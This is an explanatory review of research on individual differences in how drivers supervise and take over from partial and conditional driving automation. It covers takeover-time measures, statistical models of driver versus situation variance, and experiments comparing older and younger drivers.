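# Individual differences in how drivers engage with and take over from driver assistance

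## What supervising and taking over from driver assistance demands

Driver assistance does part of the work of driving a car while a person stays responsible for the rest. Adaptive cruise control keeps a chosen gap to the vehicle in front, and lane centring keeps the car in the middle of its lane. Many newer cars run the two together, and on a motorway the driver may then not need to steer or use the pedals for minutes at a time. The driver still has two jobs: monitoring, which means watching the road and the system closely enough to notice when to step in, and takeover, which means returning to manual control. People vary a good deal in how they do both. In the same car on the same road, one driver may keep watching the road while another picks up a phone. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have looked for the causes of these differences in age, experience,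 mental ability, trust, personality and culture.

### Who has to watch the road

Carmakers and regulators sort automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The engineering association SAE defines these levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard it first issued in 2014. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the person at the wheel is still the driver. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, sums this up as "You drive, you monitor", and PAVE (2026), a public education campaign, tells drivers, "You must constantly supervise these support features". At Level 3, conditional automation, the system drives and the person may look away to read or watch a film, but must stay available to take over when the car signals.

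Some Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so hands-free driving doesn't reliably indicate a system's level. *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* (Bierenkoven) describes a San Francisco demonstration of Mercedes's newest Level 2 system. It drives to whatever address the driver gives it, but the driver still has to watch the road.

In the United States, the share of models with Level 2 systems rose from zero in 2016 to 33.8% in 2023, according to *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (PARTS, 2024), which uses data from nine carmakers with about 80% of the market. Almost all the 2023 cars with automation had this partial kind, because Level 3 has barely reached the market. In early 2026, Heise's *Autonomous Driving* listed only the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS as offering Level 3. BMW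 charged €6,000 extra for its system, which could be used on motorways at up to 60 km/h. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) reports that both makers then replaced Level 3 with supervised systems. BMW's head of development said that demand was too weak for a profit (S&P Global, 2026). Level 3 may return, since General Motors plans to introduce it on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (Walford, 2026), and Volkswagen is testing it in China and aims to deliver cars with it in 2027, according to *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026).

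Most takeover experiments simulate conditional automation (Level 3). *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues) reviewed 71 papers, all on Level 3, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles with the same focus. Typically, a participant in a simulator does a permitted task on a tablet, hears a chime, and has a few seconds to start driving. A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, but may hear no chime and have to notice a fading lane marking or a stopped lorry that the system has missed. Takeover times from the simulator measure how quickly people respond to an alarm, and are weaker evidence of how well they notice trouble unprompted, which is the harder part of supervising a Level 2 car.

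### From switching on to steering clear

A takeover is the end of a longer chain, and drivers can differ at every link.

Supervising driver assistance begins with the decision to switch it on. Drivers who readily trust machines or enjoy gadgets will presumably use it more and on harder roads, while wary drivers may use it only on empty motorways. Most experiments remove this choice by telling participants when to use the automation. Cooper and colleagues followed 30 drivers for six to eight weeks and found that they did fewer side tasks when they could choose whether to use Level 2 than when the researchers told them which mode to use. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a large meta-analysis, includes no other such comparison. The evidence is therefore limited, but it is a reason to be careful with results from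 drivers who had no choice.

While the system is on, the driver either monitors it or does something else. Which they do could depend on complacency potential, a measured tendency towards attitudes that lead to too little checking, and on sensation seeking, an appetite for stimulation. Vasta and Biondi suspect that supervising bores drivers, who then look for something to bring their mental load back up to a comfortable level. If so, people who tolerate boredom badly should be the first to stop monitoring.

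Then something has to catch the driver's attention. Under conditional automation this is the takeover request, a sound, light or vibration. Under partial automation it may be only the event itself. Drivers may differ at this step because of their eyesight, hearing and ability to shift attention. Driving experience may also matter, since a practised driver may read brake lights far ahead as a warning. Trust matters here too, because a driver who doesn't expect the system to fail has less reason to look for signs that it is failing.

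How quickly drivers get their hands and feet back to the controls depends on their mobility and on what they were holding. Stiff joints could slow an older driver. But this step may vary less than one would guess. Liang and colleagues discuss two earlier research teams who noticed that the time people take to get physically ready hardly changes from one takeover situation to another, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. This finding is about differences between situations, not between people.

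Deciding what to do takes longer when there is more to consider. Among the younger drivers in an experiment by Körber and colleagues, average takeover time rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Drivers had to move their hands no further in dense traffic, so they probably spent the extra time working out whether the next lane was free. Differences in working memory, speed of thought and experience may explain why some drivers take longer to decide than others.

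The last step is the manoeuvre, which depends on the driver's control of the car and preference for hard or gentle braking. In practice, the steps overlap. Cao and colleagues describe an opening stage in which drivers act on intuition before they understand the situation. By then, a driver can have both hands on the wheel and still not know why the car chimed.

### Measuring a takeover

Suppose a car under conditional automation is travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 metres a second) and issues a takeover request because a broken-down lorry is blocking the lane about 245 metres ahead. The car would hit the lorry in 8 seconds. This interval between the request and the collision is called the time budget. If the car issues no request, the time budget starts at the first sign of trouble.

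Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal input. The most common threshold for that input is turning the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal through 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues cite an average of 2.72 seconds from an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases. In the example, a driver who takes 2.7 seconds travels 83 metres before steering or braking. The table compares that driver with two slower ones and gives the constant deceleration each would need to stop short of the lorry (the square of the speed divided by twice the distance left).

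| Takeover time | Distance covered first | Distance left | Time to collision | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s | 83 m | 162 m | 5.3 s | 2.9 m/s² |
| 4 s | 122 m | 122 m | 4 s | 3.8 m/s² |
| 6 s | 183 m | 61 m | 2 s | 7.6 m/s² |

The first driver can stop with firm but ordinary braking. The third needs an emergency stop close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road, and may not be able to stop in time on a wet one, even though all three started with the same time budget.

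Time to collision is the time left before impact if speed and course stay the same. With a stationary lorry, it starts out equal to the time budget. If the lorry were moving at 80 km/h, the gap would close at only 30 km/h, and the car would take more than 29 seconds to close the same 245 metres. Researchers usually report the lowest value reached between the request and the end of the manoeuvre, as a measure of how near the driver came to a crash.

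The minimum time to collision is one measure of takeover quality, which is how safely the driver handles the manoeuvre. Other measures are collisions, the hardest braking, and how much the car wanders in its lane. A fast takeover can be unsafe, for example if a startled driver wrenches the wheel after one second. The quality measures can also conflict. Radlmayr and colleagues objected that a driver often gets a comfortable-looking minimum time to collision by braking abruptly.

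Comparing takeover times across experiments is also risky because research teams measure them differently. Cao and colleagues found that teams stopped timing at thresholds ranging from a quarter of a degree of steering to 10 degrees. Thirty of the 71 papers they reviewed timed how quickly the driver switched the automation off, which need not involve any steering or braking. Times also differ between simulators and real cars. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the research literature. Comparisons between drivers are therefore safest within a single experiment, where everyone was timed the same way.

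### Traits and states, skill and style

A driver may be slow to take over because of a trait or a state. A trait is a lasting characteristic, such as age, working memory or a general readiness to trust machines, while a state is temporary. Liang and colleagues distinguish three states that people easily confuse: drowsiness, the pull towards sleep; fatigue, exhaustion that long, monotonous watching can cause even without sleepiness; and arousal, the general level of activation, which harms performance when it is very low or very high.

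Traits and states influence each other. A person who bores easily may tire sooner of watching an empty road, in which case the trait affects their supervision through a state. But a state can also arise in anyone. In a simulator study of 48 people, Miller and Boyle found that the average glance away from the road grew longer towards the end of a 40-minute drive under partial automation. They did not find this in manual driving. Researchers can't tell the two influences apart by observing one person take over once. They have to test the same people repeatedly and see who is slow every time.

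Drivers differ in skill, meaning what they can do, and in style, meaning what they choose to do. Finding a gap in the next lane quickly is a matter of skill. Reading messages in the minute beforehand is mostly a matter of style, as is using the system on a winding road in the rain. Greater skill need not come with a more cautious style. A driver with quick reactions may rely on them and look away for longer, while a driver who knows their reactions are slow may watch the road closely and leave more distance to the car ahead.

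The usual takeover experiment measures skill much better than style, because it gives every driver the same side task and the same alarm, which removes most of the differences that style would have produced. Road studies let style vary more, but often a researcher sits in the passenger seat or drivers are not allowed to use their phones. A trait that works mainly through style, as trust and sensation seeking may well do, can look unimportant in these studies and still matter when drivers commute in their own cars.

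### What the average driver does

Vasta and Biondi compared partial automation with manual driving by pooling 41 studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) with 1,482 participants in total. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

On average, supervising the automation seems to involve about the same mental workload as driving (the estimated difference was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15). Drivers looked less at the road and more at other things with the automation on, by 0.51 standard deviations, and there was no sign that unpublished null results had inflated this figure. The evidence that drivers do more side tasks is weaker. The overall increase of 0.28 came mostly from three simulator samples with a large effect (0.76), while the increase in the road studies was 0.11, which was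 not distinguishable from zero. The side-task results also showed signs of publication bias.

We can't infer from these figures how any particular driver behaves. Suppose that ten drivers, on average, spend five percentage points more of their time looking away once the system is on. Each of them might look away five points more, or nine might not change at all while the tenth looks away fifty points more. In the second case, nearly all the added danger is in one car. Takeover times are similarly skewed, with a long tail of slow responses.

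An average effect of zero can be just as misleading, as two studies in the meta-analysis show. Naujoks and colleagues observed 32 drivers on the road and found no overall difference in side tasks between manual driving and partial automation. Yet drivers who already had experience with such systems did more side tasks when the automation was on. Stapel and colleagues studied 16 drivers and found that experienced users rated partial automation as less work than manual driving, while newcomers felt no difference. Both studies are small, but the pooled result alone would not show either pattern.

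Vasta and Biondi found no effect of age on workload, glances or side tasks. However, they compared the average ages of whole samples, which ranged only from about 19 to about 53, so their test was unlikely to detect an effect specific to drivers over 70. The shift in glances away from the road was somewhat stronger in samples with more men, but this is also a comparison between groups and may reflect something else about those studies. Vasta and Biondi also deliberately excluded studies that tested individual differences between participants, so their averages don't show which drivers account for the extra looking away.

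## How much depends on the driver and how much on the situation

The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds comes from another meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which covered 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each of its 520 data points is the average for one group of drivers under one set of conditions, and these averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Groups of people don't differ thirtyfold in how fast they can grab a steering wheel, so most of that spread must come from the situations researchers put them in.

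### What changes the average

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes by comparing pairs of conditions within the same study. Drivers with a long time budget took control an average of 1.35 seconds later than drivers with a short one. Holding a device such as a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29. Drivers were 1.00 second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Six studies comparing younger and older drivers showed no consistent effect of age.

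These figures are rough. Studies defined "long" and "short" time budgets differently, so the 1.35 seconds is not the effect of each extra second in the budget. When Zhang and colleagues fitted one model to all 520 averages, allowing for other differences between the conditions, the effect of a handheld device shrank to 0.56 seconds (2.71 seconds with a device, 2.15 without).

The time budget also makes a slow takeover harder to interpret, because drivers who have more time use it to check the mirrors or shift in the seat. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver who takes over in five seconds when fifteen are available might do it in two if a lorry were closer.

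Like the averages for glances and side tasks, these figures don't show how much individual drivers differ, and neither does the spread within each group. Suppose takeover times in a group have a standard deviation of one second. Each driver might respond consistently but at a different speed from the others, or the drivers might all be alike, each fast on some occasions and slow on others. If each person takes over only once, the data look the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard deviation rises steeply with the average (a correlation of 0.82 over 397 conditions), but this doesn't show whether drivers differ more from one another when takeovers are slower or each driver becomes less consistent.

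### Predicting a single takeover

Gold (2016), in *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*, worked with single takeovers: 753 of them, by 203 drivers aged 19 to 79, from six simulator experiments. His final formula for takeover time, with rounded coefficients, is

T = 2.07 + 0.329 B − 0.147 (L − 1.94)² − 0.006 (D − 15.7)² − 0.571 ln R + 0.000212 (A − 46.2)²

T is the takeover time and B the time budget, both in seconds. L is the lane, numbered 1 to 3 from the right, and D is the number of vehicles per kilometre. R is the number of takeovers the driver has made so far, including the present one, and A is the driver's age in years. Because R enters as a logarithm, each doubling of the number of takeovers shortens the takeover time by about 0.40 seconds.

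For a 46-year-old in the middle lane of an empty motorway who has 7 seconds to take over and is doing so for the second time, the formula predicts a takeover time of 2.5 seconds. With 16 vehicles per kilometre, it predicts 4.0 seconds. Gold suggests that medium traffic slows people most because they have to work out whether they can change lanes, whereas an empty or full lane makes the decision easy.

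The other effects follow in the same way:

- Raising the time budget from 5 to 7 seconds adds 2 × 0.329 = 0.66 seconds to the takeover time.
- A fourth takeover is 0.571 × ln 4 = 0.79 seconds faster than a first.
- A 20-year-old is 0.15 seconds slower than a 46-year-old, and a 70-year-old is 0.12 seconds slower. The 20-year-old and the 70-year-old differ by only 0.03 seconds.

So the one lasting driver characteristic in the formula and the lane matter least. The figure for practice needs some caution, because all the drivers had already practised at least one takeover before the recorded drive, which makes the "first" takeover an extrapolation. The drivers with the most practice also tended to have the longest time budgets (a correlation of 0.62), so some of the effect attributed to one may be due to the other.

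Gold, Happee and Bengler published related models in 2018. Zhang and colleagues report that time budget, traffic density and repetition again predicted takeover time, while age, lane and the load of the non-driving task had only minor effects. In all six experiments behind those models, the emergency was crashed vehicles blocking the lane, so the coefficients may not apply to a faded lane marking or a motorway exit.

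Gold's formula accounts for 43% of the variation in takeover time (R² = 0.43). Its typical error (root-mean-square error) is 0.81 seconds, which is larger than the effect of two extra seconds of time budget. The remaining 57% of the variation could reflect lasting differences between drivers or variation within the same driver from one occasion to the next.

### Separating the driver from chance

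Gold gave each driver a personal baseline, a fixed amount added to or subtracted from all of that person's predicted takeover times. This is called a random effect because it treats the drivers as a random sample from a larger population. Adding the baselines to an earlier version of the takeover-time formula raised R² from 0.35 to 0.57. Gold concluded that the driver is a major source of variation and that knowing a driver's habits would make predictions much better.

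The rise in R² probably overstates the lasting differences between drivers. Gold had an average of only 3.7 takeovers per driver, so each driver's fitted baseline partly reflects chance. A driver who happened to be slow three times in a row would seem to be slow in general. The R² includes this chance variation as explained variance because it is calculated on the same takeovers used to fit the baselines.

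Radlmayr (2020), in *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, estimated the lasting differences between drivers more directly. He combined two simulator experiments in which 84 drivers, aged 17 to 73, made 299 takeovers, three or four each, always with a time budget of 7 seconds. His model adjusted for the situation (a crash site, a construction site or a motorway junction), the driver's age, and how much of the last ten seconds the driver had spent looking at the road. After these adjustments, the drivers' baselines had a standard deviation of 0.37 seconds, and single takeovers varied around those baselines with a standard deviation of 0.79 seconds.

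The intraclass correlation is the share of this remaining variation that comes from stable differences between people. Standard deviations don't add up but their squares do, so the calculation is

0.37² / (0.37² + 0.79²) = 0.137 / 0.761 = 0.18

Situation, age and gaze together explained about 17% of the variation in takeover time (R² = 0.17). Adding each driver's baseline explained another 15%, raising R² to 0.32. The remaining 68% was unexplained. The same driver in the same kind of situation took over quickly on one occasion and slowly on another, for reasons that Radlmayr's eye tracker and seat sensors did not detect.

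Drivers differ by amounts that matter, even though they account for a small share of the variation in takeover times. If baselines follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.37 seconds, the middle 95% of drivers span about 1.45 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car covers 44 metres in that time. For comparison, Radlmayr's drivers were 0.59 seconds faster to take over at the crash site than at the construction site. But takeover times vary so much for other reasons that it is hard to tell the faster drivers from the slower ones.

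The 0.18 figure also depends on who is in the sample. It rose to 0.26 when Radlmayr left out four people whose takeovers had an unusually strong influence on the model. His participants were fairly young, with an average age of 31, and drivers in a more varied sample might differ more from one another.

### Why slow drivers are hard to identify

The intraclass correlation limits how well any trait can predict a single takeover time. A trait such as working memory or trust is the same at every takeover, so it can only explain stable differences between drivers. Once age and situation are accounted for, a perfect measure of those differences would explain 18% of the remaining variation, so no trait can correlate above about 0.42 (the square root of 0.18) with a single takeover time. With Radlmayr's higher estimate of 0.26, the limit is 0.51.

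Real traits will fall well short of this. If a personality score correlated 0.5 with drivers' baselines, which would be a strong result in psychology, it would correlate only about 0.21 with a single takeover time. Researchers would need around 170 drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, and many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled had about 20. A small experiment that finds no link between a trait and takeover time therefore usually doesn't rule one out.

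Researchers can raise the ceiling by averaging several takeovers per driver, which cancels some of the luck. If ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in an average of k takeovers that reflects stable differences is kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ρ at 0.18, this gives:

| Takeovers averaged | Share from stable differences | Highest possible correlation with a trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
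| 4 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

An engineer can use the same shares to judge how much one slow response reveals about a driver. If a driver is one second slower than expected in one takeover, the best estimate is that this person's baseline is only 0.18 seconds slow. If the driver averages one second slower over 20 takeovers, the best estimate is 0.81 seconds.

Radlmayr recommends at least 10 to 20 takeovers per driver for future models. But drivers take over about a second faster the second time than the first, and by the twentieth they are well trained. If some learn faster than others, the slowest driver at the end may not have been the slowest at the start, when an unexpected request would have been most dangerous. A car that estimated its owner's baseline would have the same problem, and if it rarely issued urgent requests, it might need years to collect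 enough of them.

### Braking and safety margins

The driver's share depends heavily on what researchers measure. The table shows R² with and without the driver's baseline for both theses, and Radlmayr's intraclass correlations.

| Measure | Gold, R² | Radlmayr, R² | Intraclass correlation (Radlmayr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.17 → 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Hardest braking | 0.35 → 0.74 | 0.17 → 0.67 | 0.60 |
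| Strongest sideways acceleration | 0.20 → 0.50 | 0.56 → 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Minimum time to collision | 0.51 → 0.73 | 0.25 → 0.29 | 0.05 |

Both studies found that drivers differ strongly in braking. Radlmayr sorted each takeover into light, medium or hard braking, so his 0.60 for braking is not strictly comparable with the 0.18 for takeover time, but the difference is large. Three of his 84 drivers never braked in a takeover and always steered around the problem. Drivers also differed in which situations made them brake. Their braking habits were stable over three or four takeovers, but sex, age, annual mileage and self-described driving style did not predict who braked hard.

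Differences between drivers accounted for little of the variation in time to collision in Radlmayr's results, where the intraclass correlation was 0.05. He suggests that the road and traffic made it clear when a driver had to steer, whereas braking depended more on how risky the driver judged the situation to be. Two drivers could therefore pass the obstacle with similar margins even if one braked hard and the other barely braked.

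Gold's results conflict with this, since adding the baselines raised his R² for time to collision from 0.51 to 0.73. One possible reason is that Gold pooled six experiments. For most drivers, the time budget and training stayed the same throughout, so any effect of a particular experiment that the formula missed would look like a difference between drivers. Radlmayr's two experiments, by contrast, used the same simulator and time budget and ran over the same period.

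How the studies treated crashes may matter too. Gold counted a collision as a time to collision of zero, while Radlmayr left collisions out of this analysis. Radlmayr notes that the nine crashes in his data were too few for a model, but two drivers had six of them. Leaving them out may have removed the clearest evidence that a few drivers end up with much smaller margins than the rest. The finding that drivers hardly differ in time to collision therefore applies only to takeovers that ended without a crash.

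### Lasting characteristics and the state of the moment

If most of the variation lies within drivers, measures of how a person is coping at the time should predict a takeover better than a description of the person. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, with 57 drivers in a simulator. Each driver took over nine times, across three levels of traffic and three levels of memory-task difficulty, and always had 7 seconds before reaching a collision ahead. After exclusions, 466 takeovers remained.

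The researchers compared three sets of predictors: driver characteristics, situation awareness and spare capacity. The driver characteristics were 14 questionnaire items and scores, including age, gender, driving experience, trust, attitude to risk and style of taking over. Situation awareness is how well a driver perceives and understands the surroundings and anticipates what comes next. Spare capacity is the driver's capability minus the demands of the task, so it shrinks when the driver is less able or the traffic is heavier. The researchers measured situation awareness and spare capacity with ratings and eye movements. They used a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees.

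A model that used only driver characteristics predicted takeover time with a typical error of 1.31 seconds. Adding situation awareness cut the error by 6%, adding spare capacity cut it by 12%, and adding both cut it by 14%, to 1.12 seconds. Once the model included spare capacity, none of the 14 characteristics still significantly predicted takeover time. Situation awareness mattered more for the quickest reactions, such as looking back at the road.

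For minimum time to collision, by contrast, neither situation awareness nor spare capacity significantly improved on predictions from driver characteristics. The most important characteristics were total distance driven and age. This seems to conflict with Radlmayr's finding that drivers hardly differ in time to collision. However, 14 answers from each of 57 people are nearly enough to tell them apart, so a flexible model can use the answers to identify individuals and learn their habits without learning the general effect of mileage or age.

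The result for spare capacity is also hard to interpret, because drivers rated their capability and the demands of the task after each takeover, and someone who had just struggled would naturally report having had little to spare. Some of the eye measures, such as how often drivers checked their mirrors, describe the takeover itself, so they help to explain a slow takeover, but a car could not have used them to predict it before issuing the request. Spare capacity also partly reflects the driver, because a confident person may rate their own capability highly every time. The models left out traffic density and the difficulty of the memory task, so ratings of demand may have stood in for them. Liang and colleagues showed that general descriptions of drivers miss a good deal, but they did not cleanly divide the rest between driver and situation.

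### Men and women

The evidence on sex is inconsistent, partly because the studies measured different things. Radlmayr, with 33 women and 51 men, found no significant effect on takeover time (p = 0.82), time to collision, braking, sideways acceleration or crashes. Given the spread in his data, though, he could have missed a difference in takeover time of up to about a quarter of a second. Gold's formula and the models of Zhang and colleagues do not include sex.

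In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, gender did not significantly predict takeover time or time to collision. It was the strongest predictor of whether drivers felt they had been given enough time, and men were more likely to want more. It also helped slightly to predict how much risk drivers perceived.

Together with Vasta and Biondi's weak evidence of a difference in gaze, this suggests that sex may be related to where drivers look and how they judge a takeover, but not to how fast they respond. The evidence on perceived time is weak too, since it comes from 57 people whose driving experience and confidence may also have differed by gender. None of these results would justify giving men and women different time budgets.

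### What laboratory instructions remove

Besides giving everyone the same task and alarm, researchers may tell drivers how quickly to respond. Liang and colleagues told participants to take over immediately when they heard the request. That instruction gives everyone the same motivation, so the remaining differences mainly reflect ability. In a private car, where no one gives that instruction, one driver might finish typing a sentence before taking over.

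Researchers also discard some of the behaviour that sets drivers apart. Gold removed 18 takeovers in which people with a visual task had glanced at the road just before the request, to be sure that the task had distracted them. Liang and colleagues excluded 16 takeovers in which drivers either took control before the request or forgot to press the button that returned control to them. These exclusions are sensible in a study of distraction or response time. But a person who keeps checking the road when allowed to look away, or who takes over before being asked, supervises the automation differently from other drivers, and that difference could matter a great deal outside the laboratory.

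What participants are told before an experiment may affect how quickly they take over. Gold tested his formula on a new group of 30 drivers, who took an average of 2.54 seconds to take over on an empty road, compared with the predicted 1.95. They had read newspaper articles about automated vehicles and watched a video promoting them. Gold suggests that this might have affected their trust and therefore their takeover times, although the formula may simply have been wrong. If he is right, takeover times among people with different beliefs about automation could vary more without a standard briefing than with one.

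Radlmayr let drivers pick one of three non-driving tasks or do nothing in some of the drives in one of his two experiments. But the tasks were a visual search, a memory task and a shape-sorting toy hidden in a bag, which are poor substitutes for a phone with new messages.

The largest effect of free choice may be to turn differences between situations into differences between drivers. A handheld device is part of the situation in the laboratory, where the researcher hands it out, but on the road the driver decides whether to pick up a phone. Suppose that half of Radlmayr's drivers always held one and the other half never did, and that holding one adds the 1.33 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found within studies. The stable differences between drivers would then be much larger, and the intraclass correlation would rise from 0.18 to about 0.48, or to only 0.26 with the smaller estimate of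 0.56 seconds. In practice, most people would hold a phone on some trips and not on others, so the true figure would depend on how consistent they are.

Free choice could also hide differences between drivers, if drivers who react slowly compensate by being more careful. Their takeover times could then look ordinary until a request came when they were unprepared.

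## Older drivers

The United States has 42 million licensed drivers over 65, or 18% of all drivers (Liang, Antin and colleagues, 2021, *Examining Seniors’ Adaptation to Mixed Function Automated Vehicles*). Crashes per mile start to rise among drivers in their sixties, and older people are more likely to die in a crash, largely because they are more fragile. Driver assistance might spare them some of the work that has become tiring, but they still have to monitor the system and take over from it. Both tasks depend on perceiving and deciding quickly, abilities that usually decline with age.

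Pooled results show little effect of age. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect in six comparisons, and Gold's formula gives a 70-year-old almost the same takeover time as a 20-year-old. Results from individual experiments conflict, though, and much of the conflict seems to come from differences in what drivers were doing when asked to take over and how much time they had.

### Why age might slow a takeover, and why it might not

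Ageing could slow a driver at every step from noticing a hazard to avoiding it. Liang, Antin and colleagues (2019) collected findings from earlier research in *Examining Senior Drivers Adaptation to Mixed Level Automated Vehicles*. Older eyes take longer to recover from glare and to adapt to the dark. They are also less sensitive to motion, which makes it harder to judge the distance to the car ahead. The useful field of view, which is the area a person can take in at a glance, shrinks. Dividing attention gets harder, processing in short-term memory takes about one and a half times as long, and choosing between possible responses also takes longer. A stiff neck makes it harder to check the blind spot before changing lanes.

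Other changes help older drivers. Many avoid driving at night, in heavy traffic or in bad weather. They may use their phones less, and most have decades of practice at reading traffic. *Highly automated driving*, a study of who crashes during a takeover, found that driving experience helped predict success, although working memory mattered more. Some of older people's slowness in laboratory tests may be deliberate, because they check their responses more carefully. Even a real loss of a few tenths of a second on a reaction test may barely affect a takeover that lasts several seconds.

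### Four experiments and what the drivers were doing

Körber and colleagues (2016) compared 36 drivers aged 28 or under with 36 aged 60 or over. The drivers had 7 seconds to deal with an obstacle, in traffic of varying density. Some were also playing a question-and-answer game over a hands-free phone. The game occupied their minds but left their eyes and hands free, and they could stop at any time. The older drivers took over as quickly as the younger ones, but they braked more often and harder, and kept a longer time to collision.

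In an experiment reported in Clark's *Limited Self-Driving Vehicle Automation* (2016), 17 younger drivers (average age 20) and 18 older ones (62 to 81, average 70) chose what to do while the car drove. Each driver took over 12 times at the start of roadworks, with either 4.5 or 7.5 seconds' notice. During the automated stretches, which lasted about 20 minutes in total, the younger drivers spent an average of 340 seconds on other activities, mostly using a phone or similar device. The older drivers spent an average of 182 seconds, mostly chatting to the experimenter. Later papers sometimes cite the experiment, which Clark and Feng published in 2017, as showing that older drivers get more absorbed in side activities, but these figures suggest the opposite.

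Clark timed how long drivers took to put a hand on the wheel or a foot on a pedal, which comes before the first steering or pedal input. The two age groups did not differ significantly overall (1.80 seconds for older drivers and 2.18 for younger ones). Older drivers responded faster with the longer notice (1.50 seconds) than with the shorter notice (2.09 seconds), while younger drivers showed no clear difference. Older drivers slowed down much more once in control, averaging 51 km/h over the next 122 metres, compared with 65 km/h for younger drivers, after the car had been travelling at 72 km/h.

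Two of the older drivers either kept their hands and feet on the controls throughout or moved them there before every request to take over. Clark had no response times for them and left them out of the comparison of response times, so the figures for older drivers omit the two who were most ready to take over.

In *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving*, Li, Blythe and colleagues (2019) decided what drivers did before each takeover. They tested 37 drivers aged 20 to 35 and 39 aged 60 to 81 (average 71). Each person took over twice, once after monitoring the road for a minute and once after reading aloud from a tablet for a minute. The tablet stood 45 degrees to the left so that drivers had to face away from the road, and reading aloud let the researchers check that they were not glancing ahead. A stationary car then blocked the lane of an otherwise empty road, and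 the drivers had 20 seconds to get round it. The table gives average times in seconds, with the first three rows measured from the takeover request.

| Measure | Younger, monitoring | Older, monitoring | Younger, reading | Older, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes, hands and feet in position | 1.30 | 1.37 | 2.12 | 2.92 |
| First steering or pedal input | 2.60 | 2.35 | 3.10 | 4.47 |
| Indicator on for the lane change | 6.58 | 6.56 | 7.41 | 10.09 |
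| Minimum time to collision | 10.53 | 11.96 | 10.14 | 8.68 |

Age made almost no difference to takeover timing when drivers had been monitoring. After reading, older drivers were 0.80 seconds behind younger drivers in getting into position, 1.37 seconds behind at the first input and 2.68 seconds behind in signalling. The gap kept growing after their hands and feet were in place, which suggests that, although stiff joints might explain the first delay, older drivers also needed longer to understand the scene and choose a manoeuvre. Nobody crashed, and the one close call (a time to collision of 1.38 seconds) involved an older driver who had been reading.

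The older drivers also steered less smoothly and accelerated or braked harder in both conditions. More of them drove over 6,000 miles a year (23 of 39, compared with 9 of the 37 younger drivers). If practice helps, a comparison with younger people who drove as much might have shown a larger age difference.

All three experiments simulated conditional automation. A fourth, *Age-related differences in takeover performance* (2024), simulated partial automation over a long drive, which is closer to the cars now on sale. It compared 42 older drivers (average age 65.5) with 40 younger ones (average 37). Some had to monitor the road, while others could do side tasks. A hazard appeared after 7.5 minutes and again after 38.5 minutes.

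Older drivers behaved more cautiously in several ways. They used adaptive cruise control for less of the time, looked at side tasks less and grew less drowsy. Even so, they took longer to take over, braked or swerved harder and wandered more in their lane. They also looked at each point for longer and moved their eyes in smaller jumps, so they explored less of the road scene. When they did side tasks, they took over more slowly and had more collisions.

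### Reconciling the results

The time budget alone can't explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues suggest that older drivers keep up when a takeover is urgent but take their time when they have 20 seconds, which would explain why earlier experiments with 4.5 to 7.5 seconds found no difference. Laboratory tests of complex reactions give this some support, since older people can match the speed of younger ones but make more mistakes. But in Li and colleagues' own experiment, drivers had 20 seconds both after reading and after monitoring, and the older drivers were slower than the younger ones only after reading.

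How much the task kept drivers from watching the road therefore seems to matter more. Körber's drivers could look up during the phone game. Clark's could put down what they were doing, or could watch the road while talking with the experimenter. In an experiment by Molnar, described by Li and colleagues, drivers had no side task and decided when to switch the automation on. Those aged 65 to 75 behaved much like those aged 25 to 45. In all of these experiments, older drivers could watch the road if they wanted to.

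The 2024 experiment fits this pattern less well, because its older drivers did worse overall even though they did fewer side tasks. One difference is that its drivers had to monitor for more than half an hour, which is harder than monitoring briefly. Li's drivers monitored for only a minute before a voice told them to take over. But the older drivers in the 2024 experiment were less drowsy than the younger ones, which is evidence against sleepiness as the cause. *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, a review of 29 articles, also reports that younger drivers are more prone to drowsiness and older drivers are worse at taking over.

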